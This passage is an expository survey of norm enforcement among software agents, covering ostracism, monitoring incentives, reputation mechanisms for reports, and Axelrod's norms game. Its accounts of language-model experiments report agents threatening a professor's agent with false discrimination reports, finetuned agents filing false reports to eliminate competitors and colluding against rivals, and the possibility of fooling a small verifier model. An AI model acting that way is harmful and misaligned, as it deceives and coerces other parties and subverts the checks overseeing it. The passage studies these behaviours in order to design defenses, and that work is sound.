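Now suppose that C is meek. V cheats A and B as before, then reaches D through C and cheats it too. D informs C and refuses to deal with V again, but C ignores the report and offers V its other neighbours, E, F and G, which V also cheats. V has now broken the norm six times against agents that enforce it, twice the earlier limit, although only C's behaviour has changed. All six enforcers now shun V, but V can still cheat C as often as it likes, because a meek agent never refuses to interact.

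C's passivity therefore hurts its neighbours as well as itself, because V can use C's links as if they were its own. Violators can use each other's links in the same way. In the forum example, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues estimate that ten violators that don't enforce the norm could cheat norm-abiding agents about 90 times, or nine times each, if all the other agents use all four behaviours. This estimate counts only each violator's own norm-abiding neighbours. By the logic of their proof, two linked violators can also reach each other's neighbours, so the true limit may be well above 90.

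### Too much punishment or too little

If several agents see the same violation, each of them may punish it. This does little harm with ostracism, because a violator that two neighbours have blocked is no worse off than the rules intend. But fines add up: if the right fine for a forbidden post is 5 tokens and four agents each collect it, the violator loses 20. Agents that keep separate records, as in the architecture of Yan and colleagues, wouldn't notice the excess unless they told each other which sanctions they had applied.

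Assigning each case to a particular agent prevents duplicate sanctions. Yan and colleagues do this with rules that oblige bob to apply alice's fine. If bob fails to act, the violation goes unpunished and another rule removes him. That rule is a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish, and it needs its own enforcer.

Failure to punish is the more serious problem for ostracism. An enforcer has to remember every violator it knows of and check this record whenever another agent asks it for names. An agent that skips this work is a second-order free rider. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues deliberately left the agents' motives out of their model, so their results show what happens if a given share of agents enforces the norm, but not why any agent would.

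Victims can also have a reason not to report. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, analysed communities whose members share information about a cheat and shun the cheat while continuing to cooperate with each other. They found that a victim may do better by cheating someone else than by reporting truthfully. If ostracism is permanent, this temptation is so strong that two partners can't sustain more cooperation than they could with only their own threats against each other.

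Ali and Miller's remedy is forgiveness, which lets ostracism achieve more than two partners could alone. The enforcers that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues simulated never forgive. They leave for later study a variant in which enforcers lift a block after some number of rounds, and wait longer if they know of more violations. A designer who expects self-interested agents has good reason to start with that variant.

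### Uneven power among peers

Even when every agent in a network has the same right to punish, an agent's power depends on its position. An agent that is the only connection between two parts of the network can separate them by refusing to let anyone through, even if everyone in both parts obeys the norm. A violator in this position can also threaten to do so unless the others leave it alone.

Punishing a violator that connects other agents can harm innocent ones. *On modeling punishment in multi-agent systems* (Thakur, Governatori and Sattar, 2012) gives an example with seven compliant agents and one violator. When the compliant agents cut their links to the violator, one of them loses its only connection and can no longer interact with anyone. Two others lose an intermediary, which may lower their trust in each other if they judge strangers by recommendations.

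Thakur and colleagues propose adding links between compliant agents until nobody needs the violator as an intermediary. They prove that finding the set of links that requires the fewest resources is NP-complete in the versions they studied, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Faster methods can find approximate solutions. New links can't replace any special skills the violator had, so the other agents may still have to choose between punishing it and using its services.

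New links also open new routes for violators. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest treating a new link as "high risk" at first. An agent would interact with the newcomer at the other end but wouldn't give it any names until it had proved trustworthy. This would protect the rest of the network but delay relief for an innocent agent that needs new connections after an ostracism.

If the builders of a system control its whole structure, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues recommend a tree in which the builders run every agent except those at the ends of the branches. Every route then passes through the builders' agents, which use all four behaviours. This should work well, but it makes enforcement much less distributed. Outside agents could still refuse to interact with a violator, but only the builders' agents could cut it off from the others.

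Peers can also misuse their power by punishing agents that complied, as some people do in experiments, or by threatening sanctions to get what they want. In a test in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a student's language-model agent pressed a professor's agent to give up an earlier commitment and accept a particular meeting time, sometimes by threatening to report the professor for discrimination. The pressure worked in three of ten runs when all agents used GPT-5.4, and in one of ten when one agent used Claude Opus 4.8.

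### Identities that outlast a punishment

All of these sanctions depend on recognising the violator later. An ostracised agent loses little if it can return under a new name. In the forum example, a violator with ten neighbours can break the norm ten times before they have all blocked it. If it returns with a new key and ten new links, it can break the norm ten more times, so with five identities it can commit up to 50 violations.

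The network offers some protection against returning violators, because a newcomer needs at least one existing agent to accept a link from it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest imposing sanctions on agents that accept links too freely if violators then use those links. But their simulations had a fixed set of agents and links, so they didn't test whether such sanctions would keep a returning violator out.

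Chugh and colleagues propose a more direct solution as part of a "social harness". A harness is the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory and messages. A personal harness handles an agent's dealings with its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The social harness would handle its dealings with other principals' agents, and it has five layers:

1. **Identity.** The harness signs each message, so that recipients can verify which agent sent it and which known principal that agent represents.
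2. **Communication.** Groups get reliable messaging in an agreed order, with operations such as collecting one reply from every member.
3. **Personal firewalls.** Each agent's firewall checks messages against its own policies and its trust in the sender. The agent can ignore a bad message, stop dealing with the sender or report it.
4. **Shared norms.** Agents agree on who may speak next and about what, in some cases through a formal contract that the firewalls can check.
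5. **Institutions.** Agents keep signed records that nobody can secretly alter. Institutions can inspect these records and revoke a violator's access.

The harness combines local exclusion by any agent with general exclusion, which an institution orders and the agents' own firewalls carry out. Suppose an agent on the content platform keeps sending fraudulent offers. A recipient can immediately block it through its own firewall, which affects only the two of them. If an institution later examines the records and revokes the sender's access, all participating firewalls refuse its messages. Registering a new agent under the same principal wouldn't help the violator much if the firewalls took the principal into account.

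Chugh and colleagues included institutions because an individual agent may not see enough to protect itself. In one of their experiments, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about its availability on a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, and no single conversation contained a violation that the professor's agent could have punished, but an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. In every run, the professor's agent revealed its availability and named events on its calendar.

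So far, Chugh and colleagues have tested only one component of this design, ordered group messaging, which is part of the communication layer. Their experiments had agents schedule meetings, mostly with existing harnesses, to find out what goes wrong without a social harness. Group messaging cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 10 when one agent used Claude Opus 4.8, and 20 to 25 when all used GPT-5.4, compared with one-to-one messaging in which each agent kept all its conversations in a single memory. It didn't clearly make agents better at agreeing on a time. In groups with five teaching assistants, success rose from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4 alone and fell from 90% to 80% with the mixed models, a difference of one run in ten each way.

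The identity, firewall, norm and institution layers are still proposals, and none of the experiments excluded an agent. The firewalls may be a weak point, because they would use a language model to judge what a message means. In the experiments, agents sometimes cancelled existing commitments because of a false claim, even when they had recognised that nobody had verified it. Chugh and colleagues also leave open who would write the policies that institutions enforce. If a single body could revoke identities on every firewall, its mistakes would be as hard to escape as those of a central authority.

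## Detecting violations and judging accusations

A monitor, meaning whoever observes behaviour to detect violations, can miss a violation or report one that never happened, and both errors weaken deterrence. In the public goods game, where a violator gains 12 tokens, a fine of just over 24 is enough if the monitor catches half of all violators. If the monitor also accuses a quarter of the agents that complied, complying lowers an agent's chance of being fined only from a half to a quarter. The fine then has to exceed 48 tokens, which is more than the 44 a violator holds at the end of the round.

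### What a monitor can see

A monitor can run inside an agent or observe it from outside. An internal monitor has access to the agent's state and plans, so it can check norms about reasoning as well as conduct, but it needs the cooperation of whoever wrote the agent. On an open platform, where agents come from many programmers, monitors usually have to work from outside and can observe only messages and actions.

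An external monitor is often a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state when certain events occur. For example, if agents must label each post within a minute, a new post puts the machine in an undecided state. It moves to "complied" if the agent adds a label in time, and to "violated" if the minute ends without one. The machine can also record which event caused the violation, which helps if the agent later disputes the finding. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of norms that the machine tracks.

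Many monitors have only a partial view, so they cannot distinguish some histories from others. The content platform may recognise a copyrighted image, for instance, but have no record of whether the agent bought a licence. The designer can give the monitor more information, perhaps by making agents submit their licences, or weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it. Other norms are observable in principle but take too much computation to check, such as one that would require comparing each new image with every copyrighted picture in existence.

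A designer can also split the work among several monitors, which process events in parallel so that no single machine holds all the data an attacker might want. But the monitors have to exchange observations, which uses bandwidth and may delay detection. This exchange matters most for violations that no single monitor can detect alone. In the calendar experiment by Chugh and colleagues, only a monitor that combined the conversations could have detected that someone was collecting the professor's schedule for the whole week.

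Many published designs for normative systems include the monitor only as an abstract component, without an implementation. This makes it easy to overlook that an agent monitoring its peers has its own goals. It may skip monitoring to save effort, or accuse a rival to gain an advantage.

### Paying agents to find violations

The token mechanism of Alechina and colleagues, in which posting costs a token and finding a forbidden post earns several, is meant to stop agents from skipping the work. In the simpler version of their model, violations are accidental: agents don't know that a post is forbidden and gain nothing extra from it. Suppose one post in five is forbidden, so a find earns five tokens. Each submission then goes through these steps:

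1. The posting agent pays one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. Every agent with fewer than a threshold number of tokens, such as five, volunteers to check the post. The mechanism picks one volunteer at random.
3. If the volunteer finds nothing wrong, the post goes up and the volunteer earns nothing.
4. If the volunteer finds a violation, it shows the evidence and the mechanism discards the post. A randomly chosen agent that holds at least five tokens pays the volunteer five.

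Checking takes some effort, so an agent leaves it to others until it might soon run out of tokens for posting, and only then volunteers.

Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is a threshold at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently from the rest. Volunteers then check every post, and no forbidden post goes up.

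There is also a bad equilibrium in which nobody volunteers to monitor, every post goes up unchecked, and no agent has a reason to start checking. The platform can steer agents away from it by announcing the good equilibrium and asking them to follow it, or by threatening to shut down if nobody monitors.

With more tokens in circulation, agents are less likely to be unable to post, but if the average holding reaches the threshold, agents stop volunteering and the system breaks down. When many agents join or leave, the mechanism therefore multiplies every balance by the same factor to bring the average back to its target.

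Monitoring is not always worthwhile. If one post in five is forbidden and a check costs a tenth of what a post is worth to its author, monitoring raises total welfare only if each published violation costs the platform more than 1.5 times the value of a post. The cost of a copyright lawsuit would easily exceed that, but the harm from a slightly irrelevant comment might not.

### Why monitors cannot stop every deliberate violation

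The result changes if agents choose to violate the norm because a forbidden post is worth more to them. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is then impossible in equilibrium, as long as monitors earn tokens only for finds. The proof assumes the opposite and arrives at a contradiction:

1. Suppose that monitors catch every forbidden post.
2. An agent gets nothing for a post that the platform discards, so every agent submits only permitted posts.
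3. Monitors now have nothing to find. Checking costs effort and never pays, so a volunteer does better by claiming to have checked a post without looking at it.
4. With nobody looking, a forbidden post would go up, and it is worth more than a permitted one. Agents therefore start submitting forbidden posts, which contradicts step 2.

Monitors that are rewarded only for finding violations need some violations to keep working. A larger reward doesn't solve this, because a monitor that never finds a violation earns nothing, however much the platform offers for finding one.

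The mechanism therefore lets the designer choose a small violation rate to tolerate. Suppose a forbidden post is worth 2, a permitted one is worth 1, and the tolerated rate is 5%. The platform has half of all posts checked, and a checker earns 1/0.05 = 20 tokens for each violation found. The platform decides whether to have a post checked only after the agent submits it, because an agent that knew the decision in advance would cheat whenever its post wasn't going to be checked.

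At this checking rate, a forbidden post is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average, the same as a permitted one. A check again earns one token on average. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 50 are forbidden. Monitors check 500, catch about 25 of the forbidden posts and miss the other 25, which are published.

Since agents are indifferent between the two kinds of post, nothing in their own payoffs makes them violate exactly 5% of the time. The platform corrects this by adjusting the checking rate. If the tolerated violation rate is β*, the observed rate is β and a forbidden post is worth κ, it checks each post with probability

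1 − β*/(β × κ).

If the observed rate rises to 10%, the platform checks 75% of posts. A forbidden post is then worth 0.5 on average, so agents submit fewer of them. If the rate falls to 4%, the platform checks 37.5%, and a forbidden post is worth 1.25. Alechina and colleagues rightly call this perverse, because the platform makes it more rewarding for agents to break its own norm when they comply too often. It does this because monitors would otherwise stop looking.

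### What a committed authority could do

An authority that pays its own monitors could avoid this. That conclusion follows from the same payoffs but is not one of the theorems. If the authority checks each post with probability p, a forbidden post is worth 2 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the 1 a permitted post is worth whenever p is above one half. At a checking rate of 51%, for example, a forbidden post is worth 0.98, so a self-interested agent always prefers a permitted post and no violations occur.

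The impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because these monitors' pay doesn't depend on finding violations. The amount of checking is also almost the same, 510 posts per 1,000 instead of 500. But the authority has to pay for the checking and commit to it even though it never finds a violation. If agents suspect that it will cut its monitoring budget after a year of empty reports, the circular reasoning returns. An authority that uses outside monitors would also need to know that they are actually checking.

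In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) studied how to motivate a monitor in a general economic setting. He proposed a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, which gives it a reason to do so even when its observations are private and costly.

Planted violations are a practical way to test monitors. Police departments run integrity tests on their own officers, and US government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to see whether patrols would notice. The content platform could plant forbidden posts as 5% of all submissions and keep the reward at 20 tokens. A check would then earn one token on average even if no agent broke the norm, and with a checking rate just above one half, no agent would want to break it. Like the 51% rule, this result is derived from the model. Planting works only if monitors can't tell the planted posts from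 real ones and the platform withdraws any that they miss.

### How well the token economy holds up

The proofs concern very large populations, so Alechina and colleagues simulated smaller ones. They used two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and a 20% rate of accidental violations. They recorded the share of agents holding each number of tokens and measured the distance between this distribution and the predicted one. With 1,000 agents, the distance stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05, which they thought might still be tolerable.

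Even when every agent began with either no tokens or nine, the distribution of tokens came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent. In another version, five agents paid one token each for a find instead of one agent paying all five. This avoided sudden large losses and converged at least as fast, but left more agents with no tokens.

The researchers programmed the simulated agents to follow the threshold rule. The simulations therefore support the claim that tokens keep circulating, but the claim that self-interested agents would choose this rule rests on the proofs.

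Two agents might try to exploit the rewards by having one submit forbidden posts for the other to find. Random selection removes the gain, since a member of the group is as likely to have to pay for a find as to collect the reward. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that has spent its balance can't get more by leaving and returning under a new name. Sabotage is harder to prevent. In the basic version, the agents keep the token records themselves and the system stops if any two records disagree, so a single agent can stop it by lying. Alechina and colleagues suggest standard methods for reaching agreement even when some agents lie. These methods work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if the agents can use cryptography.

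The mechanism also depends on evidence that anyone can check almost instantly. This prevents false accusations, because monitors must show a real violation to collect a reward. It therefore works better for identifying an exact copy of a copyrighted photograph than for judging a comment that some readers find abusive. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to communities such as Wikipedia, where members may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. There, a violation is a submission that most members would consider below the community's standards. The extended mechanism combines tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a judgement according to how it compares with other people's judgements of the same thing. The paper reports that the mechanism keeps undetected violations rare and resists collusion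 among monitors. But the majority view is the only standard, so an agent with a correct but unpopular objection has no better evidence to appeal to.

### Reports as weapons

Competing agents can also gain directly from accusations, because if a report removes a rival, the reporter benefits whether or not the rival did anything wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how language-model agents use this kind of reporting power in three simulated environments.

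| Environment | Agents | What each agent does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 16 to 64 | Writes posts that advertise a product | Votes from 64 simulated users |
| Chatbots | 16 to 64 | Answers the same request as a paired rival | A point if it wins most of five simulated votes |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 | Takes up to 100 fish per round from a shared lake | The fish it catches |

The norms came from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage rules, and the fisheries code of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. In every round, an agent could report any other agent and give a reason in its own words. The only sanction was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more.

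Half the agents in each run were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by finetuning, or further training, an existing model on a narrow set of examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks too. They gave the other bad agents one of three prompts. In the mildest, they told the agent to win at all costs. In the next, they hinted that it could abuse reports, and in the last, they explicitly told it to use reports as a weapon. They finetuned good agents on good advice and secure code, or gave them a friendly prompt.

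At first, every report led to the removal of its target. The finetuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones in all three environments, although their prompts told them to comply. In the social media and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports, which they had not been trained to do, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. One agent reasoned that a product seemed to compete with its own and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened rivals or asked other agents to file reports against a third agent.

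In the fishing environment, the same finetuned agents reported mostly real violations. According to Ye and Steinhardt, this is because an advertiser benefits from losing any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most from removing whoever is emptying the lake. Agents with the mildest bad prompt didn't make this distinction and filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

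Finetuned versions of a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. The rate of false reports didn't change clearly with the number of agents. This may mean that abuse benefits an agent whenever it is possible, or that these models don't adjust their strategy to the amount of competition.

### Checking reports and weighing reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for handling reports. The first, Naive, removes every reported agent. The second, Checked, sends each report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. If the verifier is confident that a violation occurred, the platform removes the accused. Checked doesn't penalise false reports, so a reporter can try again in the next round, and every attempt uses the verifier's time.

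Backfire adds a penalty: if the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter. This discourages false reports, but it treats an honest agent that makes one mistake the same as an agent that accuses everybody.

RepVote keeps a reputation for each reporter instead. If the verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

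A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier checks the case only when that score reaches 2/3. Afterwards the suspicion score returns to zero, and everyone who contributed to it gains or loses reputation. A single report from a newcomer is therefore enough to start a check, while a report from an agent with a poor record needs further reports against the same target.

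An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing false reports with true ones. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation returns to exactly 2/3 each time, and it can continue indefinitely. EscRepVote closes this loophole by making each false report cost more than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, the formula becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

An agent with four valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 6/9, or 0.67, under RepVote, so its next report still triggers a check by itself. Under EscRepVote, the two false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, and its reputation is 6/16, or 0.375. It would need 14 more valid reports, 18 in total, to get back to 2/3.

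The difference grows over time. An agent that wants to stay at or above 2/3 throughout can include 100 false reports among its first 300 under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote. In both cases, it has to make enough valid reports before each false one to stay above the threshold. A fixed penalty that counts every false report three times would allow 42 false reports.

Both reputation mechanisms reduce a false reporter's influence, but neither removes an agent for reporting falsely. The platform removes false reporters only if the verifier confirms other agents' reports against them. The verifier also decides whether an accused agent is guilty. Reputation improves accuracy indirectly, by blocking doubtful accusations before they reach the verifier, which sometimes confirms false ones. For example, if the verifier wrongly confirmed one false report in ten, blocking 30 false reports would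 save three innocent agents from removal on average.

### Where each mechanism fails

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed after every round. They combined these into a score that is 1 if a mechanism does no better than random removal and higher if it mostly removes violators. The table shows the average scores over eight runs with different random seeds.

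| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
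| Chatbots, win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

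Naive is worse than random removal in five of the twelve settings, including all three in which agents had instructions to abuse reports. Checked matches or beats it everywhere. Checked also scores highest in the social media and chatbot environments when bad agents have only the mildest prompt. These agents filed comparatively few false reports there, so reputation had less abuse to filter out.

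Backfire has the highest score in five settings, all with prompts that hint at abuse or demand it. When most false accusations come from bad agents, a false accusation is good evidence of a bad agent, and removing the reporter, as Backfire does, works very well. Backfire also has the lowest score in the table, 0.72, for chatbots with finetuned agents. Good agents sometimes file mistaken reports, the verifier sometimes rejects correct ones, and under Backfire either error can remove a good agent.

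EscRepVote comes first or second in eleven settings, beats RepVote in ten, and never scores below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of bad agents to expect, which seems reasonable given how badly Backfire can fail. EscRepVote uses less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings, though the difference ranges from 37% less to 71% more.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other penalty factors, they reran some settings with four seeds instead of eight. EscRepVote with the same factor of 3 scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 on social media with finetuned agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 in the chatbot environment with the mildest prompt. The scores for the other factors were also erratic. A factor of 3 did best in six of nine settings, but the data don't support choosing a more precise value. The large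 failures of Naive and Backfire are more convincing than the ranking of the rest.

The runs were also too short to reveal a problem in EscRepVote's formula. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's reputation eventually falls to zero if the agent keeps filing any fixed share of false reports, and they count this as a strength. But the formula penalises honest mistakes as much as lies. Suppose an honest agent is wrong, or the verifier wrongly rejects its report, once in every 20 reports. After 120 reports, six have been counted as false and the agent's reputation is about 0.64, too low to trigger a check alone. After 400, it is about 0.38. A platform that ran for months would gradually stop acting on reports from its most active honest reporters, unless old mistakes expired.

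Bad reporters would have a reason to start over under a new name, since a newcomer's report counts in full. The populations in the study were fixed, so no agent could try this. Giving newcomers' reports less weight at first would help, much as the token mechanism starts newcomers without tokens, but someone would then have to believe an honest newcomer's first report.

### Who judges the judge

Detection is distributed under these mechanisms because any agent can start a case. Judgement and punishment are central, with one verifier deciding the case and only the platform able to remove an agent. In the token mechanism, the volunteer that finds a violation also judges it, and other agents can check its evidence. Ye and Steinhardt's design can handle norms that require interpretation, such as a ban on deceptive claims, but the outcome then depends on how a language model interprets the norm.

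The verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, is deliberately small and uses little enough compute to process many reports. It is given only agents' actions, not their reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a sophisticated agent could target the verifier directly, presumably by means such as wording its posts so that a small model misreads them, but they didn't test this. An agent that could reliably fool the verifier would get its false reports confirmed and gain reputation with each one.

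A second language model, GPT-5 mini, produced the "true" labels for the scores from the agents' reasoning and actions. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 for 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment, but it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that the stronger judge labelled violators. Some removals that the scores count as mistakes may therefore have been correct. The labels are also binary, so an agent that GPT-5 mini flagged for one clear violation counts the same as one that broke a norm in every round.

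The division into good and bad agents is just as stark. Real populations would include careless agents, agents that comply until they start losing, and agents whose owners change their instructions halfway through. Removal is a harsh penalty for most of these. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as alternatives, which would make a wrong verdict less harmful but would weaken deterrence.

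Reports in the study were voluntary, so violations that nobody reported went unpunished. Ye and Steinhardt propose paying a small bonus for confirmed reports, or requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds to stay on the platform. The bonus would have the problem that Alechina and colleagues identified. If it stopped all violations, agents would have nothing to report and no reason to keep looking. Compulsory reviews would keep agents submitting verdicts, but an agent could approve everyone without reading anything unless the platform planted some violations to catch agents doing this.

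## The cost of punishing and whether enforcement lasts

A platform can pay agents to look for violations, as in the token mechanism, but someone must also pay for the punishment, even though everyone benefits from it. In the public goods game with four agents, suppose one agent keeps its 20 tokens while A, B and C contribute theirs. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the violator, A pays 8 tokens to remove 24.

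| Agent | Before the punishment | After it | Next round, if the violator now contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 44 | 20 | 32 |
| A, which punishes | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| B and C, which do not | 24 each | 24 each | 32 each |

The restored contribution is worth 20 × 0.4 = 8 tokens per round to every other member. A recovers the cost of punishing after one round and profits from the second round on. Punishing can therefore suit even a selfish agent, if the group stays together and the violator changes its behaviour. But B and C get the same 8 tokens per round without paying to punish, and A never catches up with them. All three want the violator punished, but each would rather leave it to the other two, so the violator goes unpunished if they all wait.

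A also ends the round with less than the violator. This matters if agents or their owners copy whoever earns the most. An owner might replace unprofitable agents with copies of profitable ones, and punishers could then disappear even though the group does better with them. Researchers use evolutionary models to study populations of this kind.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and described it in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents each get four chances per generation to break a norm. At each chance, the model draws a probability S that any given agent would see the violation. The agent knows S before it decides.

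Each agent has two traits, which take one of eight values from 0/7 to 7/7. Boldness determines whether it violates the norm: it does so if its boldness is greater than S. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it has seen. The payoffs are:

| Event | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Violating the norm | +3 for the violator, −1 for every other agent |
| Punishing a violator | −2 for the punisher, −9 for the violator |

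An agent with a boldness of 3/7 violates the norm whenever S is below about 43%. If S is 20% and the other 19 agents have an average vengefulness of one half, it can expect 19 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.9 punishments. It gains 3 points from the violation and loses about 17 from the punishments.

At the end of a generation, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Axelrod didn't specify how he kept the population at 20, so Galan and Izquierdo deleted or copied agents at random. Three bits encode each trait, and every bit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent is copied, so about one bit flips per generation in the whole population.

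Axelrod ran the model five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low values of both, and one with low boldness and high vengefulness, the only combination in which agents both obey the norm and enforce it.

These could all be stages of one process. Boldness falls first, because bold agents attract a lot of punishment. Violations are then rare, but punishing the few that occur still lowers vengeful agents' payoffs, so vengefulness falls too. Once vengefulness is low enough, a single bold mutant can violate the norm with little risk, and its descendants take over. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

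### Punishing agents that do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm that obliges agents to punish violations. In the metanorms game, when an agent sees a violation and ignores it, each of the 18 agents other than these two may notice, again with probability S. An agent that notices the omission punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the target loses 9.

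An agent that has seen a violation now weighs the 2 points it would lose by punishing against the risk of doing nothing. If all the others are fully vengeful, it can expect to lose 9 × 18 × S = 162S points if it does not punish. Punishing therefore loses fewer points when S is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. In all five of Axelrod's runs, boldness ended low and vengefulness high.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but in 1,000 runs of a million generations, the norm had usually collapsed by the end. Their analysis shows why the norm can last so long and still fail. An agent that violates the norm gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, which puts the violator 4 points ahead. If everyone punishes, the violator loses 171S on average, but each rival also loses 2S by punishing it, so its lead shrinks by 169S. The violator comes out ahead only if S is below 4/169, about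 2.4%. A population is stable if every agent is fully vengeful and has a boldness of exactly 4/169.

But this state can collapse if boldness drops a little further. The only remaining violations are then ones that almost nobody can see, so an agent that ignores one is very unlikely to be caught, and agents that don't punish do slightly better. As they spread, the risk of ignoring a violation falls. With average vengefulness at one half, for instance, punishing benefits an agent only if S is above 2.5%, rather than 1.2%. Eventually so few agents punish that bold ones can take over.

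Vengefulness can also fall by chance, even when punishing less brings no cost advantage. When nobody violates the norm, all agents have the same score regardless of their vengefulness, so random copying can lower it a long way before the next violation.

The outcome also depends heavily on numbers that Axelrod chose more or less arbitrarily. In one round, an agent can gain 3 points by violating the norm but lose up to 3,078 points for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people may grumble at someone who arrives late but rarely at colleagues who let it pass. They divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, and the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. This may be because, by the arithmetic above, an agent now loses only 16.2S points for an omission, so punishing is worthwhile only if S is above about 12%.

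Raising the reward for a violation from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. The higher reward raises the stable level of boldness to 11/169, or 6.5%, so agents commit violations that others can see. Agents that fail to punish these violations get caught, so agents have to keep enforcing the norm.

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* also tests other ways of selecting agents. One of them, which seems as reasonable as Axelrod's rule, repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. Under this rule the norm collapsed much sooner, and in the long run it almost always collapsed. *The evolution of metanorms*, a separate replication, generally supports Axelrod's results. Unlike Axelrod, however, it finds that the model does not have to tie an agent's readiness to punish violators to its readiness to punish non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo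 expected the norm to fail in the long run without this tie, because agents could then obey the norm and avoid the cost of enforcing it.

### What an agent has to see before it can punish

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, found that even the collapse depends on how the program copies agents when their scores are equal. If no agent violates the norm, all scores and their standard deviation are zero, so every agent meets the condition for leaving two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program doubled the population and then deleted half of it at random, which randomly changed the mix of traits. In one such case, average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation without any violation.

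Mahmoud and colleagues copied each agent once in this situation and changed nothing else. After a million generations, 128 of 1,000 runs (13%) ended in collapse, compared with the nearly 70% they cite for Galan and Izquierdo. The mutation rate also made a large difference, but not in a consistent direction. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raised the share of collapses to 40%, while at 0.01% all 1,000 runs kept the norm. They left the reason for later work. An exact collapse rate from these models is not a reliable forecast for a real system.

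Mahmoud and colleagues' more useful criticism is that Axelrod's procedure needs someone to see every agent's score and to delete and copy agents at will, which is impossible if the agents belong to different owners. They first let unsuccessful agents copy the traits of others instead. Copying the best scorer worked for 100 steps, but the norm collapsed over a million steps because the best scorer is often an agent that broke the norm without being punished. Copying a random agent from the above-average group kept the norm in every run.

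Under the metanorm, an agent can also punish a bystander for ignoring a violation that the punisher never saw. When Mahmoud and colleagues allowed this only for agents that had seen the original violation, every run with copying ended in collapse. Roughly, if seeing the violation and seeing the bystander ignore it are independent, a potential punisher sees both with probability S². The expected loss from ignoring a violation then falls from 162S to 162S², so punishing a violation is worthwhile only if S is above 1/9, or 11%, even when every agent is fully vengeful.

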